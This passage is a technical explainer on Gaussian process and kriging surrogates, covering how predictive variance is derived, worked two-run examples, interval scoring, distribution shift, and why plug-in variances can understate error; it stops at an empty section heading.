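# Gaussian process and kriging uncertainty as a guide to when a learned predictor can be trusted beyond its data

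## What does a surrogate's prediction interval claim?

A surrogate is a fast statistical model that stands in for a slow computer simulation or a costly experiment. Simulation researchers also call it a metamodel or an emulator. Engineers run the simulator at a limited number of inputs, fit the surrogate to the results, and then use it to predict the output at other inputs. One family of surrogates, kriging or Gaussian process regression, gives both a predicted output and a variance for any new input. From these an engineer can compute a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true output with a stated probability such as 95%. Many users treat a narrow interval as a sign that they can rely on the prediction and a wide one as a warning.

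Surrogates are useful because simulators can be slow to run. According to the textbook chapter *Historical Perspective*, many need minutes, hours or days for a single run, and the number of possible inputs grows very quickly with the number of variables. In the chapter's example, the weight of a light aircraft's wing depends on nine design variables, so trying every combination of ten values for each would take a billion runs.

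### A tidal turbine and twenty runs

The Bay of Fundy in eastern Canada has some of the highest tides in the world, and a turbine on the sea bed could turn part of the tidal flow into electricity. Ranjan, Haynes and Karsten (2010), in *A Computationally Stable Approach to Gaussian Process Interpolation*, describe a simulator that solves the equations of tidal flow for a turbine at a given location and returns the extractable power, averaged over a tidal cycle of 12.42 hours. The choice of location matters because it affects the power, and they estimate that making and installing a first prototype would cost roughly 20 million dollars. The simulator is deterministic, so the same location always gives the same power.

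Bingham, Ranjan and Welch (2016), in *Design of Computer Experiments for Optimization, Estimation of Function Contours*, use a simplified version with two inputs, the turbine's position along and across the current. They start with 20 simulator runs, following a rule of thumb of ten per input, and spread the locations evenly over the map. Inputs at which the simulator has been run are called design points. The full map has only 533 grid locations, and they ran the simulator at all of them, so they can compare the surrogate's predictions with the simulator's actual output.

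To predict power at the other locations they fit a Gaussian process (GP). A GP is a probability distribution over functions, under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. The analyst supposes that the unknown power surface is one draw from such a distribution. What the draws look like depends mostly on the kernel, the function that gives the assumed covariance between the outputs at two inputs. A common choice, written here for a single input, is

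$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The amplitude $\sigma_f^2$ sets how far the function strays from its average. The length-scale $\ell$ sets how quickly correlation fades with distance. The correlation between two inputs is 0.61 at one length-scale apart, 0.14 at two, and about 0.01 at three. If the length-scale were 500 metres, a run 100 metres away would nearly determine the output at a new location, and a run 1.5 kilometres away would give almost no information about it. With several inputs, each usually gets its own length-scale. The analyst rarely knows these values beforehand and estimates them from the runs.

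Fitting then amounts to keeping only the functions that agree with the 20 results. Their average is the prediction, and their variance at a given input is the predictive variance. This variance is zero at the design points, where the functions all agree, and grows with distance from them. The calculation takes a few lines of linear algebra.

A 95% prediction interval at a new location means that, among functions of the kind the kernel describes that also fit the runs, 95% pass through that range. The probability comes from the assumed random process, since the tidal simulator itself is deterministic. *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments* (Sacks, Welch and colleagues, 1989) models a deterministic output as if it were the realization of a random process, because this gives a statistical basis for choosing runs and for attaching uncertainty to predictions. If the real surface is not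 of the kind the kernel describes, a correctly calculated interval may still be wrong about the simulator.

For the next run, Bingham and colleagues chose the location with the largest expected improvement, meaning the average amount by which a new run would beat the highest power so far, 109.7 megawatts (MW). The GP predicted 123.5 MW there with a standard error of 5.67, giving a 95% interval of about 112 to 135 MW. The simulator returned 159.7 MW, which is 6.4 standard errors above the prediction. Under a normal distribution, the probability of a result at least that high is less than one in a billion.

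Bingham and colleagues mainly blame the locations of the first 20 runs, which were in areas where power changes gently, while the new run was near a steep peak. The GP had in effect learned its kernel from gentle changes and applied it to a region of steep ones. When they refitted the model with all 21 runs, the standard errors at one edge of the map, which had barely reached 15, often exceeded 15 or even 20. They had added no run at that edge, so the intervals there widened because the estimated process had changed.

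The variance helped guide the search to run 21, the best location on the whole grid, even though the interval it implied was badly wrong. A surrogate's success at choosing the next run is therefore weak evidence that its intervals can be trusted.

### From gold ore to computer experiments

Kriging is named after Danie Krige, a South African mining engineer who noticed in the early 1950s that ore blocks that looked rich from their samples turned out on average poorer than expected. He corrected the estimate for each block by pulling it towards the average grade of the whole deposit, with a weight from linear regression. Georges Matheron, a French mining engineer, generalized the idea around 1960. He gave every sample its own weight and chose the weights to minimize the variance of the estimation error, requiring them to sum to one. Pierre Carlier coined the French *krigeage* in the late 1950s,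 and Matheron translated it into English, according to *kriging understanding allays intimidation*, an article on the US Geological Survey's website.

Sacks and colleagues brought kriging to computer experiments in 1989. They replaced Matheron's positions in the ground with a simulator's design settings, so that two wing designs could be "near" each other in the way two boreholes are. Machine-learning researchers later adopted the same calculation under the name GP regression. An engineer with 20 runs in an abstract space has little data for checking the assumed covariance, whereas a geologist can often study how ore grades vary over distance from a great many samples.

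### Two sources of doubt, and two intervals

Many simulators, unlike the tidal one, contain chance. A simulated call centre with random arrivals gives a different average wait on each run, even with the same number of staff. The doubt about the next result then has two parts, which Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*, call epistemic and aleatory. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about the underlying function, and more data reduce it. Aleatory uncertainty is noise in the output, and it would remain however much data one collected. For a GP with constant noise the total variance is a sum:

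$$\text{Var}(y \mid x, \text{data}) = s^2(x) + \sigma_\varepsilon^2$$

Here $s^2(x)$ is the variance of the function at $x$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of the noise. *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (Wu, Moloko and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the split with four small GPs, fitted to five or ten points, with and without noise. Going from five points to ten shrinks the uncertainty band when the data are exact, but with noisy data a band remains even though ten points cover the range well.

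Whether uncertainty counts as noise or as missing knowledge depends on what the analyst measures. Nemani and colleagues fit a model to data from a function of two inputs but give it only one of them, and the resulting uncertainty is large. The model treats variation due to the hidden input as noise, and repeating the same measurements would not remove it. Adding the second input reduces the uncertainty substantially.

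An interval for the mean response uses only $s^2(x)$ and concerns the long-run average output at $x$, while a prediction interval uses the whole sum above and concerns a single future output. Suppose the noise in the call centre's average wait has a standard deviation of 3 minutes and the function's standard deviation at some staffing level is 1 minute. The 95% interval for the mean is then the prediction plus or minus 2 minutes, and the prediction interval is plus or minus 6.2 minutes. If many more runs cut the function's standard deviation to a quarter of a minute, the interval for the mean shrinks to plus or minus half a minute, but the prediction interval only shrinks to about plus or minus 5.9 minutes. A manager choosing a staffing level for the year may want the interval for the mean, but one who must make a promise about tomorrow's average wait needs the prediction interval. For a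 deterministic simulator, the noise term is zero and the two intervals are the same.

Neither interval covers the difference between the simulator and the real system. Wu and colleagues separate the error from replacing a simulator with a surrogate, which disappears if one runs the simulator itself, from the error of the simulator, whose physics may be wrong or incomplete. The tidal interval covers only the first error, so even if it is exactly right about the simulator's output, the real turbine could perform differently.

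### Scoring an interval

Analysts judge a set of prediction intervals by its coverage, the share of true outputs in a held-out test set that fall inside their intervals. A single miss, even one as bad as run 21, is not enough to judge the set. The intervals are calibrated if their coverage matches the stated probability, so 95% intervals contain about 95% of the outputs.

Average coverage can hide poor coverage under particular conditions. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 hours of power-plant output, 100 of them very hot. If the intervals contain every output in the cooler hours but only half of those in the hot ones, overall coverage is 95%, but in a heatwave an operator can expect the intervals to miss half the time. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) divides each test set into bands,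 such as ranges of humidity, and reports the lowest coverage in any band with at least 15 test points. The paper treats this as a practical proxy for coverage at each individual input, which no method can guarantee from a finite sample.

Coverage has a second weakness, which is that anyone can obtain it for free. An interval from minus infinity to plus infinity always contains the answer and helps nobody. Hence the need to report width too, which Lawal and colleagues divide by the range of the target so that they can compare data sets. To rank methods they use the Winkler score, which combines width and misses. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ with stated probability $1-\alpha$, and a true output $y$, it is

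$$W = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0)$$

A lower interval score is better. The score is the interval's width, plus a penalty when the output falls outside the interval. The penalty is $2/\alpha$ times the distance to the nearer end, which is 40 times the distance for a 95% interval.

With the factor $2/\alpha$, a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true 2.5% and 97.5% points as the ends of a 95% interval. Raising the upper end by a small amount adds that amount to the width, but reduces the penalty by $2/\alpha$ times as much whenever the output lies above that end. The two effects balance on average when the output lies above the upper end with probability $\alpha/2$, which is 2.5% for a 95% interval. The same reasoning applies to outputs below the lower end.

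In run 21, the interval was 22 MW wide and the output lay 25 MW above it, which gives a score of about 1,026 including the penalty for the miss. Quoting 0 to 200 MW everywhere would have scored 200. The narrow intervals could still have a better average score over many locations. If they missed by that much at one location in twenty and held elsewhere, their average would be 72. If they missed by that much at one location in five, it would be 223, worse than the uninformative range.

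### Three ways for the future to differ from the data

All these scores depend on which cases go into the test set. If the analyst picks them at random from the same data as the training cases, they will resemble the training cases. Inputs and conditions in actual use may differ from those cases, and some differences matter much more than others.

Covariate shift occurs when the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and output stays the same. For example, a power plant whose records come mostly from cool days may face a summer with many hot ones. If the records include a few days as hot as these, the old and new inputs overlap, and an analyst can give those days more weight.

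A predictor extrapolates when new inputs no longer overlap with its data. If a heatwave is hotter than any day in the plant's records, the operator has no observed errors at those temperatures. Any prediction interval there depends on the model's assumptions about how the function continues, and Lawal and colleagues point out that no method calibrated on the old data can guarantee the interval's coverage.

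Conditional shift is a change in the relation between inputs and output, and it can occur even when the inputs look familiar. Lawal and colleagues use records from a cheap air-quality sensor on an Italian city road, where a certified instrument measured the true concentration of carbon monoxide. They train on the hours before December 2004 and test on those after. On any single input, at most 1.6% of the later readings lie outside the earlier range. But winter weather and the ageing of the sensor change the concentration that a given reading corresponds to, so a model can be wrong even on inputs that appeared many times in its training data.

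A GP's variance grows with distance from the design points, so it may provide a warning in the heatwave. It provides none for the sensor, whose winter readings are not far from its summer ones. Nemani and colleagues observe that designers use the variance mainly to decide where to run the simulator next, and rarely to recognize unfamiliar inputs. They add that designers make little effort to check its quality once they have built the surrogate, probably because their predictions stay within fixed design limits. Outside those limits, do wide intervals identify the predictions that will fail, and are narrow ones a good reason to trust the rest?

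## How is the predictive variance of a kriging model calculated?

A kriging model's predictive variance is calculated from the kernel, the positions of the design points and an assumption about the function's mean, so whether a narrow interval deserves trust depends partly on these. Geostatisticians derive the variance by finding the weighted sum of the data with the smallest expected squared error, while machine-learning researchers usually condition a normal distribution on the data. The two derivations give the same formulas but rest on different assumptions, which affects what the variance means.

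### Weights that minimize the expected error

Suppose an engineer has run a deterministic simulator at design points $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and wants to predict its output $f(x)$ at a new input $x$. We assume the process has zero mean and a known kernel, although in practice the engineer estimates the kernel's parameters from the same runs. The vector $\mathbf{y}$ holds the observed outputs. The kernel gives the covariance between the outputs at any two inputs. The matrix $K$ holds these covariances for every pair of design points, and the vector $\mathbf{k}$ holds them for $x$ and each design point.

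Kriging predicts $f(x)$ by a weighted sum of the data, $\boldsymbol\lambda^\top\mathbf{y}$. For any choice of weights, the expected squared error is

$$E\big[(f(x)-\boldsymbol\lambda^\top\mathbf{y})^2\big] = k(x,x) - 2\boldsymbol\lambda^\top\mathbf{k} + \boldsymbol\lambda^\top K\boldsymbol\lambda$$

The term $k(x,x)$ is the variance of the output before any runs. The middle term lowers the error when the weights fall on runs correlated with $f(x)$. The last term is the variance of the weighted sum, which is large when heavily weighted runs are correlated with one another, because such runs mostly repeat the same information.

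Setting the derivative with respect to the weights to zero gives $K\boldsymbol\lambda = \mathbf{k}$, so the best weights are $\boldsymbol\lambda = K^{-1}\mathbf{k}$. Putting them back into the two expressions gives the prediction and its variance:

$$m(x) = \mathbf{k}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad s^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{k}$$

Geostatisticians call this simple kriging. If the mean is a known function $\mu(x)$ instead of zero, the engineer subtracts it from the data, applies the same weights to the residuals, and adds $\mu(x)$ back. The variance does not change.

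The derivation uses only means and covariances, so $s^2(x)$ is the smallest expected squared error of any linear predictor, whatever the distribution's shape. Concluding that 95% of outputs lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the prediction also requires assuming a normal distribution.

### Conditioning a normal distribution

A GP includes that assumption from the start. Before any runs, the observed outputs and the unknown one have the joint distribution

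$$\begin{bmatrix}\mathbf{y}\\ f(x)\end{bmatrix} \sim N\left(\mathbf{0},\ \begin{bmatrix}K & \mathbf{k}\\ \mathbf{k}^\top & k(x,x)\end{bmatrix}\right)$$

We can find the distribution of $f(x)$ given $\mathbf{y}$ by writing $f(x) = \mathbf{k}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{y} + e$, where $e$ is the remainder. The covariance between $e$ and the data is $\mathbf{k}^\top - \mathbf{k}^\top K^{-1}K$, which is zero. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so $e$ still has mean zero and variance $k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{k}$ once the data are known. Given the data, $f(x)$ is therefore normal with the mean and variance of simple kriging.

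In the *Regression* chapter of their 2006 textbook on Gaussian processes, Rasmussen and Williams describe the predictive variance as the prior variance $k(x,x)$ minus a positive term that represents the information the observations give about the function at $x$.

The least-error derivation gives $s^2(x)$ as the squared prediction error averaged over all the data sets that the random process could have produced at the design points. If the process is Gaussian, $s^2(x)$ is also the expected squared error given the one data set that the engineer has. Otherwise it may not be. For example, if the output is mostly flat with occasional jumps, $s^2(x)$ can be right on average but too large for data sets without a jump and too small for those with one.

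### Two runs, worked by hand

Suppose a kriging model has a squared-exponential kernel with variance 1 and length-scale 1, a prior mean of 0, and two runs, with outputs of 1 at $x=0$ and 2 at $x=1$. The covariance between the two outputs is $e^{-1/2} = 0.6065$.

At $x=0.5$, halfway between the runs, the covariance with each is $e^{-1/8} = 0.8825$. The equations for the weights are

$$\lambda_1 + 0.6065\,\lambda_2 = 0.8825, \qquad 0.6065\,\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 = 0.8825$$

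and both weights come to $0.8825/1.6065 = 0.5493$. The prediction is $0.5493 \times 1 + 0.5493 \times 2 = 1.65$. The variance is $1 - 2 \times 0.8825 \times 0.5493 = 0.030$, a standard deviation of 0.17, and the 95% interval runs from about 1.31 to 1.99. The prediction lies above 1.5, the average of the two outputs, because a smooth function with mean zero that is well above zero at two nearby points probably bulges upwards between them.

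At $x=2$, one length-scale beyond the last run, the covariances are 0.1353 with the run at 0 and 0.6065 with the run at 1. The weights are $-0.3679$ and $0.8297$. The negative weight on the run at 0 lets kriging continue a slope, so the rise in output from 1 to 2 increases the prediction. The pull towards the prior mean of zero is stronger, though, and the prediction is 1.29. The variance is $1 + 0.1353 \times 0.3679 - 0.6065 \times 0.8297 = 0.547$, so the standard deviation is 0.74.

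At $x=4$ the covariances have fallen to 0.0003 and 0.0111. The runs give almost no information about the function there, so the prediction is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.9999, close to the prior value of 1.

### When the mean is unknown

Engineers seldom know the mean of the process in advance. According to Amini and Van Nieuwenhuyse (2025), in *A Tutorial on Kriging-Based Stochastic Simulation Optimization*, the most common choice in the literature is ordinary kriging, which assumes that the mean is an unknown constant $\beta_0$ and estimates it from the runs.

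The average error of a weighted sum is now $\beta_0$ times the difference between the sum of the weights and 1. It is zero for every possible $\beta_0$ only if the weights add up to one, which is the condition Matheron imposed on ore samples. Minimizing the expected squared error under that condition, with a Lagrange multiplier, gives

$$m_{OK}(x) = \hat\beta_0 + \mathbf{k}^\top K^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{1}\hat\beta_0), \qquad \hat\beta_0 = \frac{\mathbf{1}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{y}}{\mathbf{1}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{1}}$$

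$$s^2_{OK}(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{k} + \frac{(1-\mathbf{1}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{k})^2}{\mathbf{1}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{1}}$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The new term accounts for the uncertainty from estimating the mean. The reciprocal of its denominator, $1/(\mathbf{1}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{1})$, is the variance of the estimate $\hat\beta_0$. In the numerator, $\mathbf{1}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{k}$ is the sum of the simple-kriging weights. Near the data this sum is close to 1, so the prediction hardly relies on the estimated mean and the term is small. Far from the data the sum is close to 0, so the term is close to the full variance of $\hat\beta_0$.

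In the example, $\hat\beta_0$ is 1.5, with a variance of 0.803. The variance would be 0.5 if the two outputs were independent, but they are correlated and so provide less information about the mean. At $x=4$, the simple-kriging weights sum to 0.007. The extra term is therefore $0.993^2 \times 0.803 = 0.79$, and the predictive variance rises from 1.00 to 1.79.

Universal kriging replaces the constant with a regression, such as a straight line or a quadratic, whose coefficients are unknown. Let the vector $\mathbf{g}(x)$ hold the regression terms at $x$ (for a line, 1 and $x$) and let the rows of the matrix $G$ hold the same terms at the design points. The variance is

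$$s^2_{UK}(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{k} + \mathbf{u}^\top(G^\top K^{-1}G)^{-1}\mathbf{u}, \qquad \mathbf{u} = \mathbf{g}(x) - G^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{k}$$

The matrix $(G^\top K^{-1}G)^{-1}$ is the covariance matrix of the estimated coefficients. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ is the part of the trend at $x$ that the simple-kriging weights do not reproduce from the runs. When the trend is a single constant term, the formula reduces to ordinary kriging. Roustant, Ginsbourger and Deville (2012), in *DiceKriging, DiceOptim*, note that a Bayesian analysis with a completely flat prior on the coefficients gives the same mean and variance, so the conditioning derivation also applies here.

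The assumption about the mean has little effect between the two runs but a large effect beyond them. The table gives the prediction, with its standard deviation in brackets, for the same two runs and kernel.

| Input | Mean known to be 0 | Constant mean, estimated | Straight-line mean, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x=0.5$ | 1.65 (0.17) | 1.50 (0.20) | 1.50 (0.20) |
| $x=2$ | 1.29 (0.74) | 2.10 (0.88) | 3.00 (1.19) |
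| $x=4$ | 0.02 (1.00) | 1.51 (1.34) | 5.00 (3.37) |

With an estimated constant mean, the standard deviation levels off at 1.34 far from the data. With an estimated linear mean, it keeps growing and reaches 8.5 at $x=10$, because a small error in the slope becomes a large error far from the data. The predictions at $x=4$ range from 0 to 5, depending only on the engineer's choice of mean.

### The variance does not depend on the observed values

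The vector $\mathbf{y}$ appears in the formulas for the prediction but not in those for the variance. Once the kernel is fixed, the variance therefore depends on the locations of the runs but not on their outputs.

Suppose the run at $x=1$ had returned 20 instead of 2. Given only the output of 1 at $x=0$, the GP predicts 0.61 at $x=1$ with a standard deviation of 0.80, so 20 would be 24 standard deviations away. An engineer would conclude that the kernel's variance of 1 is far too small for this function. If the kernel is not changed, the prediction at $x=0.5$ moves to 11.54 but the standard deviation is still 0.17, which gives a 95% interval from about 11.2 to 11.9. A surprising result can widen the intervals only if the engineer uses it to re-estimate the kernel.

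If the kernel is fixed, adding a run never raises the variance at any input. With $n+1$ runs, the predictor could give the new run zero weight and match its earlier variance, so the best weights do at least as well. Had Bingham and colleagues kept their old kernel after run 21, every standard error on the tidal map would have stayed the same or shrunk, despite the large prediction error.

The same property lets engineers calculate the variance before they run the simulator. In *Designs for Computer Experiments*, Sacks, Schiller and Welch (1989) searched for the inputs that minimized the average variance over the region of interest. They chose nine design points for a model of propane breakdown with two unknown reaction rates. They had no data yet to estimate how fast correlation fades, so they assumed a value that lost little efficiency over a wide range of possible true values. An earlier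 study of the same problem had used a three-by-three grid and ordinary least-squares regression. On 10,201 test points, the new design with kriging cut the average squared error by a factor of 8 to 10. Both the design and the predictor had changed, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

For their larger problem, methane combustion with seven reaction rates and 79 runs, they could compare the calculated variance with actual errors. At 200 random new inputs, the average squared error was about three times the average calculated variance. They judged the order of magnitude correct, but cautioned that an expectation over hypothetical functions need not measure the error on the one function the simulator computes.

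### Zero variance at the design points

If the new input is the design point $x_i$, the vector $\mathbf{k}$ is the $i$-th column of $K$. The best weights are then 1 for run $i$ and 0 for the others, so the prediction equals the observed output and the variance is $k(x_i,x_i) - k(x_i,x_i) = 0$. The weights already add up to one, so the extra term in ordinary kriging is also zero.

Zero variance at the design points is correct for a deterministic simulator. If the simulator is noisy, the analyst adds the noise variance to the diagonal of $K$, and the variance at those points is no longer zero. Roustant, Ginsbourger and Deville point out that, without noise, the prediction passes through the data and has zero variance there for any kernel. Agreement at the design points is therefore not evidence that the kernel suits the data. In the example, a length-scale ten times too long or too short would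 still give predictions of exactly 1 and 2 at the two runs, with zero variance.

Close to a design point, the errors at neighbouring inputs are strongly correlated, so an engineer can compare two designs fairly precisely even when their individual intervals are wide and overlap. The conditioning formula also gives the covariances between these errors when $f(x)$ is a list of several unknown outputs. In the example with a known mean of zero, the standard deviations at $x=1.5$ and $x=2$ are 0.39 and 0.74. If the two errors were independent, the standard deviation of the difference between the outputs would be 0.84, but their correlation is 0.94, which reduces it to 0.40.

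### The cost of exact calculation

Software splits $K$ into triangular factors (Cholesky factorization) instead of inverting it directly. According to *Regression*, this takes about $n^3/6$ operations for $n$ runs, and each variance at a new input then takes about $n^2/2$ more. For the 20 tidal runs, the factorization takes about 1,300 operations, far less than a second on a computer. But doubling the number of runs multiplies the factorization work by eight, and the analyst has to repeat the factorization for every trial value of the kernel parameters.

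The memory needed grows with the square of $n$. The textbook chapter describes a data set of 44,484 measurements from a robot arm, used to learn the torque that a given movement requires. Their covariance matrix has about two billion entries, which take up 16 gigabytes in double precision. *A Unifying View of Sparse Approximate Gaussian Process Regression* (Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen, 2005) put the practical limit of the exact method at a few thousand data points. Faster computers have since raised that limit, but computing time still grows with the cube of $n$.

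The usual remedy is to summarize the data by the function's values at $m$ chosen locations, called inducing points, with $m$ much smaller than $n$. The approximation assumes that the observed outputs and any new output are related only through these $m$ values. Fitting then takes on the order of $nm^2$ operations, and each variance takes on the order of $m^2$. With the 4,096 inducing points that the textbook chapter used for the robot arm, both counts fall roughly a hundredfold. Faster predictions matter when a program needs many of them quickly, as in the quadcopter flight controller of *Efficient sparse GP-MPC with accurate mean and variance propagation* (2026).

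In the now common variational version, *Uncertainty-Aware Flow Field Reconstruction Using SVGP Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) gives the variance as

$$s^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}_u^\top K_{uu}^{-1}(K_{uu}-S)K_{uu}^{-1}\mathbf{k}_u$$

Here $\mathbf{k}_u$ holds the covariances between the function's value at the prediction point and its values at the inducing points, $K_{uu}$ holds the covariances among the inducing-point values, and $S$ is the covariance of those values after fitting. If the data fix the values exactly, $S$ is zero and the formula is that of simple kriging with the inducing points in place of the design points. If the data contain no information about them, $S$ equals $K_{uu}$ and the formula gives the prior variance. The variance now grows with distance from the inducing points, so it can be large near real data if no inducing point is close.

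Older approximations could err in the opposite direction and understate the variance. One of them, the subset of regressors, treats the whole function as a fixed combination of its values at the inducing points. In the two-run example with inducing points at 0 and 1, it gives a variance of zero at every input, including $x=4$, because the two runs determine both of the model's free quantities. Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen attribute such overconfidence to the small family of functions that the approximation allows. A related method, the deterministic training conditional, predicts the same mean but restores the missing variance, and here it gives the exact kriging values.

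Inducing points also distort the estimate of the noise. Bauer, van der Wilk and Rasmussen (2016), in *Understanding Probabilistic Sparse Gaussian Process Approximations*, compared two methods, the variational one and FITC (the "fully independent training conditional"), on 100 noisy data points with a single input. The exact GP estimated a noise standard deviation of 0.274. FITC, with eight inducing points, estimated almost zero, because it has a second noise-like term, large away from the inducing points, that can account for the scatter instead. The variational method came close to the exact result in this case, but it generally tends to overestimate the noise, which *Sparse Gaussian Processes* (2025) still lists as a well-known defect. Both errors misstate how much of the uncertainty comes from noise and how much from ignorance of the function, so an engineer who uses that split to judge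 whether more runs would help can be misled even when the total width of the interval looks reasonable. Bauer and colleagues found that extra inducing points always bring the variational method closer to the exact GP or leave it unchanged, but that FITC may place them on top of one another, which has the same effect as removing them.

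## Why can the variance be wrong even among the data?

Kriging's variance formulas treat the kernel as known, but most software estimates the kernel parameters from the runs by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameter values that make the observed outputs most probable. For a GP with mean zero and $n$ runs, it maximizes

$$\log L = -\tfrac12\,\mathbf{y}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{y} - \tfrac12\log\det K - \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi$$

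The first term of the log likelihood lowers it when the outputs are too large or too erratic for the kernel. The second lowers it for kernels that spread their probability over a wide range of possible outputs. The software then computes the variance as if the parameter estimates were the true values. Statisticians call the result the plug-in variance.

### Two runs and three length-scales

The earlier example has two runs, with outputs of 1 at $x=0$ and 2 at $x=1$, a known mean of zero and a kernel variance of 1. Its likelihood peaks at a length-scale of 1.06. The table compares three length-scales at $x=0.5$, midway between the runs.

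| Length-scale | Likelihood relative to the peak | Prediction at $x=0.5$ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 | 1.54 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.65 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 1.60 | 0.59 |

The likelihoods differ by a factor of about two, which is very weak evidence for one length-scale over another, but the standard deviations differ by a factor of 13. A 95% interval is 0.17 wide under the longest length-scale and 2.3 wide under the shortest. The predictions hardly move, so an engineer who checks only that they are stable would notice nothing wrong.

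Kleijnen and Mehdad (2013) note in *Conditional simulation for efficient global optimization* that the likelihood can have ridges and several local peaks. Kriging packages search it with different algorithms, so two packages can report different variances for the same runs.

### Correcting the plug-in variance

Let $\theta$ stand for the true kernel parameters and $\hat\theta$ for their estimates. The error of a prediction made with $\hat\theta$ is the error that would remain with the true parameters, plus the difference between the two predictions. For a GP these two parts are independent, so their expected squares add:

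$$E\big[(f(x)-m_{\hat\theta}(x))^2\big] = s^2_\theta(x) + E\big[(m_{\hat\theta}(x)-m_\theta(x))^2\big]$$

The plug-in variance leaves out the last term. It also evaluates $s^2$ at the estimates, which tends to lower it further. Den Hertog, Kleijnen and Siem (2004), in *The Correct Kriging Variance Estimated by Bootstrapping*, proved that the classic formula underestimates the variance in expectation, and they proposed estimating the true value with a parametric bootstrap. Each repetition draws artificial outputs from the fitted GP at the design points and the new input, re-estimates the parameters from the outputs at the design points, predicts the output at the new input, and records the squared error. The average over many repetitions estimates the variance, including the part due to parameter estimation. When Kleijnen and Mehdad tried this on an example with five design points and 20,000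 repetitions, the bootstrapped variance tended to exceed the plug-in one.

Thiart, Ngwenya and Haines (2014), in *Investigating 'optimal' kriging variance estimation using an analytic and a bootstrap approach*, measured the shortfall on artificial data with a known covariance. They placed 112 observations on a grid and predicted at five other locations, under weak, moderate and strong spatial correlation. To find the true error, they simulated up to 250,000 data sets for each case and re-estimated the parameters every time. The plug-in variance seriously underestimated the true error, and the shortfall grew as the correlation became stronger. Its size was not clearly related to the location of the prediction point, which agrees with Zimmerman and Cressie's 1992 finding.

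One of the two bootstraps in that comparison gave almost exactly the plug-in values. It draws new outputs from the fitted model but never re-estimates the parameters, so it leaves out the uncertainty that a correction should add. The Prasad–Rao formula approximates the missing term and also corrects the bias in the first term. It was the most accurate method for moderate and strong correlation, with an error as small as 0.1%, but it overestimated the variance by up to 11.7% when correlation was weak.

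A correct variance on average is still not enough for correct coverage. Sjöstedt-de Luna and Young, in *The Bootstrap and Kriging Prediction Intervals*, show that the coverage of a plug-in interval approaches the stated probability as $n$ grows, with an error of order $1/n$. Let $A$ be the displacement of the interval's centre, in units of the correct standard deviation, and let $B$ be the estimated standard deviation divided by the correct one. For a nominal 95% interval, their result is approximately

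$$\text{coverage} \approx 0.95 + 0.115\,\big(2E[B-1] - E[A^2] - 3.84\,E[(B-1)^2]\big)$$

The last two terms can only reduce coverage. Suppose the estimated standard deviation is 30% too low for half of all data sets and 30% too high for the other half, so it is right on average. A nominal 95% interval then has about 91% coverage, because the narrow intervals lose more coverage than the wide ones gain. Bootstrapping can estimate this loss and widen the intervals to compensate, and Sjöstedt-de Luna and Young prove that the remaining error shrinks faster than $1/n$.

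They also give an example in which the intervals between runs become accurate although the parameter estimates do not. With the covariance $\sigma^2 e^{-\theta|x-x'|}$, adding runs within a fixed range lets maximum likelihood estimate the product $\sigma^2\theta$ accurately, but not $\sigma^2$ and $\theta$ separately. Between two close neighbouring runs, the variance depends almost entirely on that product.

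Studies disagree about how much the plug-in error matters in practice, even when they are by the same two researchers. Mehdad and Kleijnen (2015), in *Classic Kriging versus Kriging with bootstrapping or conditional simulation*, conclude that practitioners may ignore it because the classic intervals are acceptable. But in *Estimating the variance of the predictor in stochastic Kriging* (2016), they repeated an experiment on a simulated single-server queue many times, compared the predictions, and found that the plug-in variance significantly underestimated the true one. Users may not notice the error because, as their 2013 paper found, searches for the best design work quite well with the classic variance. Such a search depends more on where the variance peaks than on how large it is.

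### Averaging over the parameters

A fully Bayesian treatment averages the predictions over all plausible parameter values, weighting each by its probability given the data. Suppose the engineer considers length-scales of 2, 1 and 0.5 equally probable before seeing the two runs. After the runs, their probabilities are 22%, 48% and 30%. The variance at $x=0.5$ is the weighted average of the three variances, 0.121, plus the variance among the three predictions, 0.002. The standard deviation is therefore 0.35, twice the plug-in value for a length-scale of 1.

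Most of the increase comes from the chance that the length-scale is short, which would make the variance large. Disagreement among the predictions contributes almost nothing here. The averaged variance also depends on the observed outputs, unlike the variance for a fixed kernel, because the outputs change the probabilities of the length-scales.

The method needs a prior distribution for the parameters, and the prior matters a great deal when there are few runs. If the engineer had ruled out the length-scale of 0.5 beforehand, the standard deviation would have been 0.15, slightly below the plug-in value. The method also takes more computing, since each parameter value requires its own factorization of $K$. With 10,000 parameter values, 20 runs require about 13 million operations, which a laptop does almost at once, while 4,000 runs require about $10^{14}$.

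The extra computation matters less when the simulator is slow. Huang and Wong (2025), in *Fully Bayesian Sequential Design for Heteroscedastic Stochastic Simulations*, studied a model of how wood-frame buildings respond to earthquakes. One run takes over 30 hours of processor time. After each new run, their method reweights its existing parameter values, which takes less computation than drawing a fresh set. They report more accurate predictions than with plug-in estimates, and intervals whose coverage is closer to the stated probability. They expect point estimates to do worst when the likelihood is flat or has several peaks.

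### A kernel that does not suit the function

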